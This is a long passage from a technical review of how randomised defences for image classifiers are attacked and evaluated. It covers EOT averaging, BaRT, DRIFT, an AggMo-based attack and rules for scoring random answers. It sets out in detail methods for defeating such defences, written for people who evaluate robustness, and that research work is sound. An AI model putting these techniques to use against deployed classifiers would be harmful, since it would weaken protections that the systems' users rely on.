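The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports that attacks on added noise worked best with small steps when they used one draw per step, and with larger steps when they averaged over many draws, as the clipping example would suggest. Against discontinuous activation, averaging made accuracy fall much faster per step. But when Gao and colleagues plotted accuracy against the total number of gradients, the curves for one draw with small steps and for many draws with large steps were almost the same.

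Averaging helped more when the noise was stronger. Gao and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, which adds normally distributed noise to every pixel value and takes a majority vote, here over 500 draws. They tried several step sizes for each attack and kept the best result. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is sixteen times the budget, 100 steps with ten draws each produced the attacker's chosen label on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. At a standard deviation of 0.25, the attack with one draw performed well if it ran for more steps.

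They conclude that averaging helps only when a defence is sufficiently random, and that most published defences are not. But the 5.5-point gap comes from a targeted attack, and they note that targeted attacks gain more from averaging because their goal is stricter. The gap may be smaller for untargeted attacks on the same defence.

The number of gradients also doesn't determine how long an attack takes to run. A graphics processor with enough memory can compute the gradients for all the draws in one step at once, but each step can start only after the previous one finishes. With enough memory, ten steps with ten draws each may therefore finish much sooner than 100 steps with one draw each.

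### When averaging appears to weaken the attack

In some tests, averaging has failed to improve the attack or has even weakened it. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, an out-of-distribution detector, which flags images unlike those on which a network was trained. ROSS makes copies of an image, usually 25, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each. It then scores each copy with an existing detector and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary.

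Their standard attack ran PGD for 40 steps on the existing detector's score, without any noise. They also ran an EOT attack on ROSS itself, with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255. The EOT attack was weaker, leaving the AUROC about three percentage points higher. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random familiar image a higher score than a random unfamiliar one.

Stoica and colleagues explain that the noise-free gradient is precise at this noise level, while EOT relies on noisy estimates. They cite Gao and colleagues as showing that EOT offers no advantage unless the noise is at least 0.5, which overstates the earlier result. Gao and colleagues compared only two noise levels in that experiment, 0.25 and 0.5, so they did not locate a threshold. Their attack without averaging also applied one random draw to each image, whereas the stronger attack on ROSS used no noise.

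The two attacks on ROSS had different objectives as well as different gradients. The EOT attack targeted a score built from medians, and the gradient of a median of five numbers comes entirely from the middle one. If the attack differentiated the ROSS score directly, it computed five draws at each step but used the gradients of only one or two. An attacker who knows the whole defence can always ignore the noise, so the EOT attack was probably too weak, and the result does not show that averaging is harmful at low noise. Stoica and colleagues rightly base their main results on the stronger of the two attacks.

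*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) also reports that EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD, against a defence with randomness inside the network. The claim has better support here, because the defence's accuracy also stayed stable under attacks with 1,000 steps and ten restarts. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found no significant gain from averaging more than ten draws against a defence that switches at random between paths through the network. These results don't give a general rule, since the number of draws needed depends on how much the gradients differ between draws.

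### A defence trained to make gradients disagree

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) tried to increase that difference. Their defence places one of four small neural filters, chosen at random, in front of an ordinary classifier. Training keeps the classifier accurate with every filter while pushing the gradients through different filters to point in different directions. Guesmi and Shafique argue that averaging these gradients gives an attacker a weak, incoherent signal.

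The table shows the robust accuracy of ViT-B/16, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, under PGD with different numbers of random draws. All other settings are the same.

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws | Fall from 5 to 20 draws, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% | 5.82 |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% | 13.76 |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% | 19.05 |
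| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% | 19.04 |

Using more draws lowered accuracy at every budget, by about 19 points at the two larger ones. Accuracy had not clearly levelled off. At a budget of 8/255, going from 10 to 20 draws still lowered it by 6.34 points, so the true robust accuracy may be well below 18.47%.

Guesmi and Shafique's main results use a weaker test than their experiment with 20 draws. For the same classifier at a budget of 4/255, they report 56.74% accuracy under PGD with EOT, and they describe the adaptive attack as using 40 steps and five draws. The experiment with 20 draws gives 38.57%, which is the better estimate because measured accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

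Using twenty draws per step takes four times as many gradient computations as using five, and an attack with five draws and four times as many steps might have done just as well. The experiment therefore does not show that extra draws are a better use of gradients than extra steps. It also does not contradict Gao and colleagues, who held total computation fixed in their direct comparisons and found that averaging matters when draws differ strongly.

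Random sampling is also an inefficient way to attack this defence. If DRIFT chooses its four filters with equal probability, five draws include all four only 23% of the time, ten draws 78% and 20 draws 99%. Some of the apparent robustness against five draws may therefore come from steps that missed a filter. An attacker could instead compute one gradient through each filter at every step. This gives the exact average gradient using four gradients per step, fewer than the weakest attack in the table used.

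Guesmi and Shafique also argue theoretically that divergent gradients make perturbations transfer poorly. Their argument covers only perturbations computed through a single filter, so it does not apply to an attacker who uses all four.

### Raising both numbers

An evaluator cannot know in advance whether noise or curvature limits an attack, and so has to increase both the number of draws and the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. If only one is increased, accuracy can look stable even though a better attack exists. This happens when steps are added to the four-pixel attack with one draw per step, or when draws are added to the two-pixel attack with one large step.

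A practical test is to double the draws with the steps fixed, then double the steps with the draws fixed, and repeat from the stronger setting. If accuracy falls after either change, the previous figure was too high. The step size needs tuning each time, since the best value for one draw is usually too small for ten. The original attack on discontinuous activation increased its draws from 100 at the start to 20,000 by the fortieth step, which saves computation while the attack is still far from succeeding.

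Restarts are not a substitute for more random draws or more steps. Tramèr and colleagues criticised the evaluation of a defence that randomly drops pixels and reconstructs the image, because the evaluation used many restarts but did not average over the randomness at each step. Ten separate runs of ten steps take as much computation as one run of 100, but gradients do not accumulate across runs. In the earlier illustration, each short run has a drift-to-noise ratio of about 0.5, compared with 1.6 for the long run. Because there are hundreds of thousands of pixel values and their errors are largely independent, every run gets about the same share of the values wrong, so choosing the best run gains little.

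Carlini and colleagues recommend first checking that the attack succeeds with the randomness fixed to a single draw. If it fails, the attack is probably faulty and more draws won't repair it. Once it works, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and watch how the success rate changes.

Gao and colleagues advise evaluators to start with standard attacks and add EOT only if those fail, because the simplest successful attack reveals most about a defence's weakness. This is sensible for diagnosis, but a failed one-draw attack is not enough to support a claim of robustness. Gao and colleagues expect real attackers to use as many steps and draws as they need for the attack to converge.

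Even if adding random draws and steps no longer lowers accuracy, this shows only that more gradients won't help that particular attack. Sitawarin and colleagues tested a defence that combined many random transformations on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their baseline EOT attack reduced accuracy to 70.8%, while an attack with a different loss and optimiser reduced it to 6.3%.

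## Re-evaluating a defence built from many random transformations

In 2018, EOT and BPDA defeated defences that relied on one kind of random transformation. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) responded in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* with BaRT, a defence that combines many transformations, each weak on its own. They tested BaRT with both EOT and BPDA, so the attack was adapted to the defence, at least in form. Sitawarin and colleagues later rebuilt BaRT and found that testing it with this kind of attack greatly overestimated its robustness.

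### How BaRT works

BaRT draws on 25 image transformations in ten groups. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists groups such as JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising. For each image, BaRT picks k groups, takes one transformation from each and applies them in random order. The settings of each transformation are also random. The zoom, for example, may cut 10 to 50 pixels off each edge before enlarging the image. BaRT's inventors chose these ranges by eye, making sure they could still recognise a sample of ten images.

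Mucsányi and colleagues describe BaRT as a response to EOT, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. With k = 10, the program uses every group once, which allows about 2.4 billion sequences before it picks any settings. Resizing and padding had only 12,528 patterns. But an attacker using EOT doesn't have to try every sequence. A small sample can be enough if the gradients through different sequences agree well enough, so this agreement matters more than the number of sequences.

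### The original test

BaRT's inventors attacked it with PGD, typically for 40 steps. At each step they averaged the gradient over up to 40 random draws, for a total of up to 1,600 gradients per image in a 40-step attack. They trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations during the backward pass. According to NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, they had first confirmed that they could defeat each transformation on its own.

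The table gives NVIDIA's results on ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five most probable.

| Network | No attack | Under attack | Under attack, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 78% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Inception v3 with adversarial training | 78% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, k = 5 | 65% | 16% | 51% |
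| ResNet-50 with BaRT, k = 10 | 65% | 36% | 57% |

Raff and colleagues' headline claim, a 24-fold improvement over earlier work, compares an accuracy of 36% with one of 1.5%. The lower figure comes from a network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step adversarial examples, which give almost no protection against iterative attacks. The ratio is large mainly because this baseline was close to zero. An accuracy of 36% on ImageNet would still have been remarkable, but that figure was not close to the true value.

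The defence's inventors checked whether the attack was too weak. With k = 5 and a budget of eight levels, raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 520 reduced accuracy only from 19.4% to 18.3%. They also measured the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Its average absolute value was 0.37 with one transformation and 0.016 with ten. They concluded that PGD could not find a consistent direction because no single perturbation works against so many different sequences.

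A consistent direction buried in noise would produce much the same measurements. Two unrelated random directions in an image of 224 by 224 pixels have an average absolute similarity of about 0.002, so 0.016 may reflect a weak direction that the steps share. If all of the 0.016 came from such a direction, two separate averages, each over 100 of these gradients, would have a similarity of about 0.62. Plain PGD takes the sign of each noisy gradient separately, so it makes poor use of a signal that only emerges over many steps.

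*Beware the Black-Box* points out that the original evaluation also lacked a black-box attack. Such an attack would have provided a check that did not depend on the trained networks.

NVIDIA also argues, by analogy with cryptography, that a defence such as BaRT succeeds if breaking it takes too much computation. Running all of the attacks took almost a year of computing time on the company's DGX servers. However, that year covered experiments on many images and settings, while a real attacker may need to fool the classifier on only one image. A more efficient attack would also undermine the argument.

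### Replacing the trained substitutes with exact gradients

Sitawarin and colleagues could not test the original program because its inventors, though helpful with details, were unable to release the code or the trained network. They wrote their own version for Imagenette and left out a few transformations, including one that relied on a patented algorithm and one that was too slow. Their version applied ten transformations per draw and correctly labelled 88.1% of unaltered images.

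They then attacked it with 40 steps of PGD and EOT, using a budget of 16/255 and a step size of 4/255. Between tests, they changed only how the attack handled the transformations on the backward pass. They repeated the experiment on a version of the defence restricted to differentiable transformations.

| Gradient through the transformations | All transformations | Differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
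| Mostly trained substitutes | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where available, trained substitutes elsewhere | 25.2% | |
| Exact throughout | | 26.1% |

When the attack used networks trained to imitate the transformations, as in the original evaluation, the full defence seemed to keep 52.3% accuracy. Using exact gradients wherever they existed lowered this to 25.2%, without extra steps or a larger budget. Even using the identity function as the substitute, which needs no training, made the attack stronger than using the trained networks.

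The two best attacks left almost the same accuracy on both versions of the defence, 25.2% and 26.1%. The non-differentiable transformations therefore seem to have added little protection, although they gave the inventors a reason to use substitutes.

These figures show that evaluating a defence with an attack of the original type can overstate its robustness by a factor of two. They don't give a corrected accuracy for BaRT on ImageNet, because Imagenette has ten classes instead of a thousand, and the network and the set of transformations also differ.

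### Why the substitutes failed

Part of the problem was the design of the substitute networks. Each had six convolutional layers, which compute every output pixel from a small neighbourhood of input pixels. The neighbourhood extends two pixels in each direction in five of the layers and one pixel in the last, so an output pixel can depend only on inputs at most 11 pixels away. Cropping moves pixels much farther than that. If the crop removes 50 pixels from the left edge, the first column of the result comes from 50 columns further in, so no amount of training would let the substitute reproduce it.

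Training may also have stopped at a poor approximation. Sitawarin and colleagues report that every substitute had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel value, on the scale from 0 to 1. This permits a typical error of up to 0.1, or about 25 levels, which is more than the 16 levels by which the attacker may change a pixel value. Even a low error in the output would not guarantee accurate derivatives, and the attack uses only the derivatives.

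During the attack, the substitutes also received images unlike those they were trained on. Sitawarin and colleagues, like the inventors, trained them on ordinary photographs, but only the first transformation in a chain of ten receives one. The others receive images that earlier steps have swirled, blurred or recoloured.

Finally, the backward pass goes through the whole chain, so errors accumulate. One bad substitute can spoil the gradient for every pixel value, and Sitawarin and colleagues note in their poster that the problem grows with the number of transformations. If each substitute preserved 90% of the useful part of the gradient, ten in a row would preserve only 35%. The inventors checked that they could defeat each transformation separately, but that would not have revealed this accumulation.

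The identity probably did better because it adds no errors of its own. It is a poor approximation of cropping and swirling, which move pixels, but it is roughly accurate for the many transformations that leave each pixel in place.

Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that random defences use only differentiable transformations until attackers have a reliable way to handle the others. The recommendation is about measurement and does not imply that a defence should be easy to attack. If a defence combines randomness with missing gradients, an evaluator cannot tell from a failed attack which of the two caused the failure, or whether either would stop a better attacker.

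### A tuned defence with exact gradients

BaRT might have been weak because its inventors had chosen poor settings. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore tried to build the strongest defence of this type before attacking it further. They started with 33 transformations and tuned their strengths and probabilities with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try. In each trial, they trained a network and attacked it. The final Imagenette defence had 18 kinds of transformation, applied them in sequences of 14, and averaged the class probabilities over 20 draws.

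To make every gradient exact, they replaced rounding, which JPEG compression and colour reduction both need, with a smooth formula:

smooth(x) = round(x) + (x − round(x))³.

For x = 2.4, the smooth version gives 2.064 instead of 2, and its slope is 0.48 instead of 0. The defence itself used the smooth version, so the attack and the defence computed the same function, whereas BPDA uses a substitute only on the backward pass.

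To save time, each tuning trial used an attack of only 100 steps. Later results showed that this is far too few against this defence, so the search may have favoured settings that slow an attack down over settings that stop it.

| Attack | Imagenette, budget 16/255 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| PGD with EOT (baseline) | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

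Both attacks used exact gradients, so poor gradient approximations cannot explain the gap of more than 64 points on Imagenette. One step of the new attack works as follows.

1. Make n draws, using the same transformations in the same order for all of them but different random settings.
2. Compute the logits for each draw and average them.
3. Compute the loss from the average logits, and backpropagate with extra weight on the network's skip connections.
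4. Take the sign of the gradient.
5. Add these signs to several running totals, each of which forgets the past at a different rate.
6. Move the image along the average of the totals, keeping it within the budget.

The shared order in line 1 makes the gradients within a step more alike. Each step then fits only one sequence, so its gradient is a biased estimate of the overall average. Even so, sharing the order was enough on its own to reduce accuracy under the EOT attack from 70.8% to 51.4%. It also saves time because the program can apply each transformation to all the draws at once.

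### Averaging before or after the loss

EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses, while the defence averages the probabilities and then picks a label. With cross-entropy, a few extreme draws can dominate the average loss without having as much influence on the defence's answer.

A hypothetical example with two classes and two draws shows the mismatch. The defence misclassifies an input when the mean probability of the true class across the two draws is below 0.5.

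| True-class probabilities | Mean cross-entropy | Mean probability | Averaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.00001 | 5.76 | 0.495 | Wrong |
| 0.999 and 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.505 | Right |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.45 | Wrong |

The last perturbation gives the true class the lowest mean probability and fools the network on both draws, while each of the others fools it on only one. Yet its mean cross-entropy is by far the lowest, so an attacker who maximises mean cross-entropy would rate it the worst. That attacker would even prefer the second perturbation, which does not fool the averaged defence, to the third, which does.

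The gradient has the same problem, because cross-entropy gives the most weight to draws that already fool the network. In the first row, the draw that fools the network counts about 100 times as much as the other.

One remedy is to average the probabilities first and take the cross-entropy of the result, which follows the defence's own rule. Sitawarin and colleagues had more success with averaging the logits. If Z is the list of average logits, their linear loss is

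linear loss = (largest Z of any wrong class) − Z_y,

where y is the true class. The loss is positive when the average logits favour a wrong label.

The linear loss doesn't match the defence's rule either. In the example it is 3.46 for the first pair and 0.20 for the third, so it too favours the extreme pair. Its advantage is that every draw contributes equally to the gradient, however confident the network is. With cross-entropy, the weights can change enormously from one draw to the next, which adds noise. Sitawarin and colleagues found that, of the objectives they compared, the linear loss had the lowest gradient variance and EOT with cross-entropy had the highest.

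They also describe the gradient estimates from the linear loss as unbiased, since averaging and subtraction can be done in either order. This is exactly true only while the same wrong class has the largest average logit. When two wrong classes are nearly tied, different sets of random draws may direct the attack towards different labels.

The next table shows accuracy on the tuned Imagenette defence with ten draws per step.

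| Objective | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOT: mean of the cross-entropy losses | 82.3% | 73.4% | 71.7% |
| Cross-entropy of the mean probabilities | 82.4% | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| Linear loss on the mean logits | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| Linear loss with extra weight on skip connections | 80.1% | 63.8% | 51.7% |

The objectives performed nearly equally after 50 steps, so a short evaluation would have missed most of the difference. The first row is not fully comparable with the others, because all the attacks except the EOT baseline used a single order of transformations within each step. The second and third rows differ only in the objective, and the linear loss was better by almost seven points after 800 steps.

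More draws strengthened the attack with the linear loss but not the EOT baseline. At 200 steps, increasing the draws from five to 20 reduced accuracy under the linear loss from 70.7% to 62.5%, while accuracy under EOT went from 74.8% to 76.1%. Quadrupling the baseline's steps to 800 improved the attack by less than two points. An evaluator who increased both draws and steps could reasonably have concluded that the attack had converged with accuracy at about 70%, more than ten times the accuracy under the new attack.

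### Favouring the skip connections

The Imagenette network was a ResNet, which is made of blocks that each compute a correction and add it to their input. The gradient can travel backwards through a block either through the correction or along the skip connection that bypasses it. The skip gradient method, which other researchers had devised for transfer attacks, multiplies the part that passes through the correction by a constant below 1. Sitawarin and colleagues used 0.5, so the gradient along a route through the corrections of three blocks is scaled by one-eighth, while the gradient that bypasses all three is not scaled.

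This makes the gradient deliberately inexact, but it can still help because the attacker does not know which transformations the defence will draw. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the defence as an endless collection of networks with the same weights but different transformations. The attacker computes a perturbation on a few of these networks and needs it to transfer to the rest. Gradients along skip connections seem to preserve simple image features that many networks share, and in these experiments they also varied less between draws.

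Other techniques for improving transfer did not work as well. After 800 steps, the plain linear loss reduced accuracy to 58.3%, a stronger attack than aiming for a particular wrong label (59.7%), ignoring part of the network's non-linearity (65.2%) or using standard momentum (65.3%).

### Combining several momentum terms

Momentum made a much larger difference once Sitawarin and colleagues changed how the attack used it. They adopted aggregated momentum (AggMo), an optimiser that keeps several running totals v₁, …, v_B with different decay factors μ₁, …, μ_B. At each step,

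v_b = μ_b v_b + sign(G) for each b, and x moves by (α/B)(v₁ + … + v_B),

where G is the gradient and α the step size. Their best attack on Imagenette used six totals.

In the earlier illustration of noisy gradients, one draw gave the right sign for a pixel value 58% of the time. If the true gradient stays the same, a running total of such signs with a decay factor of 0.9 has the right sign about 76% of the time. With a factor of 0.99, it has the right sign about 99% of the time because far more steps contribute to it. However, a total with a longer memory responds more slowly when the gradient changes direction. Averaging several totals with different decay factors gives the attack a reliable long-term direction and some ability to follow such changes.

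MI-FGSM accumulates gradients and then takes the sign, so every pixel value moves the full step. This attack takes the sign of each gradient first and then adds up the signs. A pixel value whose gradient keeps changing sign has a total near zero and hardly moves, while one whose gradient keeps the same sign moves a long way. This difference may be one reason standard momentum did poorly in the transfer test.

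A single momentum term could also work, but the result depended heavily on its decay factor, and the best factor changed with the dataset and the transformations. An evaluator who chose the factor badly would make the defence look stronger than it is. With AggMo, the result was about the same for any number of totals from four upwards.

### What each change contributed

Sitawarin and colleagues removed parts of the Imagenette attack to see how much each mattered.

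| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| EOT baseline | 70.8% |
| EOT with one order of transformations per step | 51.4% |
| Linear loss and skip connections, no momentum | 51% |
| AggMo without the new loss | 23% |
| Everything together | 6.3% |

AggMo had the largest effect. Adding it to the linear loss and skip connections reduced accuracy from 51% to 6.3%. Even without the new loss, it lowered accuracy to 23%, though much more slowly. The near-tie between the second and third rows is hard to interpret because Sitawarin and colleagues do not state how many steps the attack in the second row took.

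The full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy began to level off. At ten draws per step, that is over 10,000 gradients per image. On a network without randomness, ten steps of PGD usually come close to the best known result. In slides for a talk on the study, Sitawarin and colleagues advise using at least a few thousand steps to evaluate defences of this kind.

Sitawarin and colleagues separately tested whether many weak transformations make a strong defence. They built defences from one group of transformations at a time and attacked each for 200 steps, with 20 draws per step. Accuracy was 8.4% for added noise, 3.6% for compression, 0.8% for geometric changes such as rotation and cropping, and zero for the other four groups. The combined defence kept 59.6% accuracy against a similar attack of the same length with a simpler optimiser, but 6.3% against the full attack. On Imagenette,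 combining transformations therefore made the attack much slower but left few images robust in the end.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the new attack reduced accuracy only from 33.8% to 29.9%, so baseline EOT had already come close to the strongest known result. A large gap between two attacks on one dataset therefore doesn't predict the gap on another. Some of the transformations work poorly on such small images, which may have made the gradients vary less, but the study does not test this explanation.

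### MIME: momentum with averaged gradients

Sitawarin and colleagues designed their attack for differentiable transformations, which the original BaRT did not use exclusively. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, proposed a simpler attack that also works on non-differentiable ones. Their momentum iterative method over expectation (MIME) averages the gradient over n draws at each step and adds the result to a single running total:

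v = γv + (1/n)[G₁ + … + Gₙ].

Each Gᵢ is the gradient with respect to the transformed image, so in effect this is BPDA with the identity as the substitute.

Rathbun and colleagues tested MIME on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, ten steps, ten draws per step and a decay factor γ of 0.5. The number after each BaRT version is the number of transformations per draw.

| Defence | No attack | Under MIME |
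|---|---|---|
| BaRT-1 | 98.4% | 3.4% |
| BaRT-5 | 95.3% | 15.0% |
| BaRT-10 | 92.5% | 43.5% |

On all three versions, MIME was stronger than both APGD and the momentum iterative method without averaging. The defence appears to become much more robust as the number of transformations increases.

That trend may be largely due to the attack's settings. MIME used 100 gradients per image, and Rathbun and colleagues say that they kept the number of steps low to limit computation. Longer sequences of transformations produce noisier gradients, so a short attack loses more strength against BaRT-10 than against BaRT-1. A decay factor of 0.5 reduces the noise only about as much as averaging over three steps would, whereas a factor of 0.99 is equivalent to averaging over about 200. Ten steps of 0.0031 also add up to exactly the budget, so the attack has no spare steps to make up for moving a pixel in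 the wrong direction.

Using the identity to approximate gradients probably also weakened the attack. In the Imagenette tests, the model's accuracy under attack was 36.5% with the identity, compared with 25.2% when the attack used exact gradients wherever they existed. For all these reasons, 43.5% is probably a loose upper bound on BaRT-10's accuracy under attack.

Rathbun and colleagues cite BaRT as keeping 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the attack by Sitawarin and colleagues. That figure is for the tuned, differentiable defence, which correctly labelled only 81.1% of unaltered images, compared with 92.5% for BaRT-10. Because the 29.9% and 43.5% results come from different defences as well as different attacks, the gap between them does not show which attack is stronger.

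## Scoring random answers and checking the attack's strength

A randomised defence can give different answers for the same attacked image from run to run, so an evaluator needs a rule for how much credit the defence gets for each image. The choice of rule can move the reported robust accuracy from almost 0% to almost 100%, with no change to the attack or the defence.

### Four scores for one image

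Suppose that a classifier mislabels an attacked image on 30% of its random draws. Its expected accuracy on that image, averaged over draws, is 0.7. If an evaluator makes ten draws and counts the image as broken after a single error, the probability of counting it as broken is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. If all ten answers must be wrong, the probability is about six in a million. If the defence takes a majority vote over 101 draws, it almost never gets the image wrong.

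The table gives the average credit for images with various error rates. The majority-vote figures are for the case where all the errors give the same wrong label.

| Share of draws with an error | Expected accuracy | Broken if wrong at least once in 10 | Broken only if wrong 10 times in 10 | Majority vote over 101 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
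| 60% | 40% | 0% | 99% | 2% |
| 95% | 5% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

Voting is part of the defence, while the evaluator chooses among the other three rules. The result of a vote can also vary from run to run, so an evaluator scoring a voting defence still has to choose one of those three.

Expected accuracy fits an attacker who gets one attempt and cannot see the random draw. Sitawarin and colleagues score their defence this way. They compute each adversarial image once, classify it in ten runs with different random seeds, and average the results.

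The ten-out-of-ten rule fits the unusual case where an attacker's image must fool ten independent checks. Athalye and colleagues used it to show that their attacks did not depend on lucky draws. But a classifier that errs on 60% of draws still scores 99% under this rule, so using it to support a new defence would hide most of the defence's errors.

### Attackers who can retry

Counting an image as broken after one error fits an attacker who can submit it repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this attacker's advantage the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it. They have in mind systems that an attacker can query easily and with little risk, and where fooling the system once is worth a lot. The attacker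 can resubmit the same image unchanged and needs to see only the returned label.

If the classifier is right with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it is right on all N attempts is pᴺ. For p = 0.99 and N = 100, this is 37%.

Two defences with the same expected accuracy can differ in how well they withstand retries. For example, two defences might both score 70%, one because it always labels the same 70% of images correctly, and the other because it is right on 70% of draws for every image. If the attacker gets ten attempts per image and needs only one to succeed, the first still scores 70% but the second scores about 3%. An evaluator can show the difference by plotting accuracy against the number of attempts.

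Lucas and colleagues studied randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and calculated how often a vote over n copies would be wrong. They compared the results with those of a deterministic version, which uses the same n noise patterns every time and so always gives an image the same answer. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less accurate than the deterministic one, even when each vote used 100 copies, as in the original defence.

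This experiment used test images without adversarial changes, so it measured the effect of repeated attempts, not resistance to an optimised perturbation. The argument that a random classifier is always more vulnerable also applies only if the attacker resubmits exactly the same image. Against a deterministic classifier, an attacker whose first attempt fails can change the image slightly and try again. An attacker who knows the fixed noise patterns can compute exact gradients through them.

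Retrying can also change which attack is best. In the earlier four-pixel example with a safety margin of 6ε, EOT never succeeded, while an attack on draw A alone succeeded half the time. If an attacker submits the draw A image ten times, all ten attempts fail only if the defence uses draw B every time, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Sitawarin and colleagues note that counting an attack as successful if it causes at least one error may be more realistic in some settings, and that the best attack would then be very different from EOT because the average matters much less.

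### Attacks that stop too early

Many attack programs stop working on an image as soon as the classifier mislabels it. This saves time on a deterministic classifier, which will make the same error again. With a randomised defence, the attack can stop after a single random draw causes an error, even if the classifier would label the same image correctly on most other draws.

Counting that stop as a success makes the defence look too weak, as in the earlier example of 100 single-draw checks. But if the evaluator reclassifies the image with new draws, the defence looks too strong, because the attack stopped too early.

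Suppose that a 100-step attack would steadily raise an image's error rate from 5% to 95%. A version that checks one random draw per step and stops at the first error has a better than even chance of stopping by step 8, when the error rate is about 12%. If it stops at step 8, the classifier would label that image correctly on about 88% of new draws, compared with 5% after the full attack.

AutoAttack, the standard test for deterministic defences, usually stops each of its attacks at the first error. Sitawarin and colleagues combined it with EOT, using ten draws per gradient, and ran it on their tuned defence, which applies many random transformations. The table gives average accuracy on new draws.

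| Attack | Imagenette, budget 16/255 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Their strongest attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On Imagenette, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by less than four points, while plain PGD with EOT lowered it by 18 points. An evaluator who relied on AutoAttack alone would have reported more than 13 times the accuracy that remained under the best attack.

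They also counted an image as broken if the classifier mislabelled it at any time during the attack. Accuracy on Imagenette was then 82.0% after the first of AutoAttack's four attacks and 77.3% after all four. This count favours the attacker, because one mislabelled random draw is enough to break an image, but accuracy was still higher than under PGD with EOT scored on new draws. Early stopping therefore explains only part of AutoAttack's weakness here.

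AutoAttack has a "random" mode for defences of this kind. It runs two versions of APGD with 20 draws per gradient and omits the other attacks. On the Imagenette defence, it did worse than the standard mode. When any error during the attack counted as a success for the attack, accuracy was 85.6% after the first version and 83.8% after the second. On new draws, accuracy was 88.6% (95% confidence interval ±0.5 points), barely distinguishable from the 89.0% without an attack.

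Carlini and colleagues warned against relying on published attacks with default settings, because researchers have adapted and tested the attacks and settings only against existing defences.

### New draws, repeated runs and error bars

The final score should come from random draws that were not used to compute or choose the adversarial image. Otherwise, lucky draws can inflate the score. Suppose an attack produces ten candidate images from ten restarts, each with a true error rate of 30%. If the evaluator tests each candidate on ten draws and keeps the one with the most errors, the chosen image will average 5.3 errors out of ten, although its error rate on new draws is still 30%. The same bias arises when an evaluator runs several attacks and keeps the best result for each image, so the evaluator should use one set of draws to choose the adversarial image and another to score it.

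The evaluator should let the attack run its full number of steps, then classify the finished images several times with different seeds. The spread between runs gives a confidence interval that accounts for the defence's random draws but not for the choice of test images. If a defence always gets the same 700 of 1,000 images right, every run gives exactly 70%, but accuracy on a different random sample of 1,000 images could easily be nearly three percentage points higher or lower.

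Sitawarin and colleagues report intervals from ten runs on one set of adversarial images, so the intervals reflect the random draws of the defence but not those of the attack. Other papers use the same plus-or-minus notation for variation between separately trained networks, so an interval is hard to interpret unless its author says what varied.

### Signs of a weak attack

An evaluation that uses a weak attack is unreliable, however carefully the answers are scored. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) lists several ways to check whether an attack is too weak, and Athalye and colleagues give a similar list. Carlini's list was a web page, which he later replaced with the longer paper he wrote with colleagues. Most of the checks follow from the principle that an attacker with more knowledge or freedom should never do worse than one with less.

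An iterative attack that fools the classifier on fewer images than a one-step attack with the same perturbation budget is probably stuck. Carlini suggests plotting the loss after each step for a single image, and trying a smaller step size if the loss does not mostly move in the attacker's favour. Against a randomised defence, the loss also jumps whenever the random draw changes, so the evaluator should plot the average loss over a fixed set of draws reserved for the plot.

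The attack's success rate should also rise with the budget ε and reach 100% when the attacker can change the image without limit, since such an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. If the attack still fails on some images, the cause is not the defence's robustness. This check uses the same attack with a larger ε.

An attack that uses the network's gradients should likewise beat one that doesn't. Thermometer encoding failed this check, but its inventors overlooked the failure. Adversarial images computed on a different network reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, below the 80% they claimed under their own white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues cite this as evidence of misleading gradients. When a black-box attack does better, Carlini recommends checking whether the images on which only that attack succeeded have anything in common.

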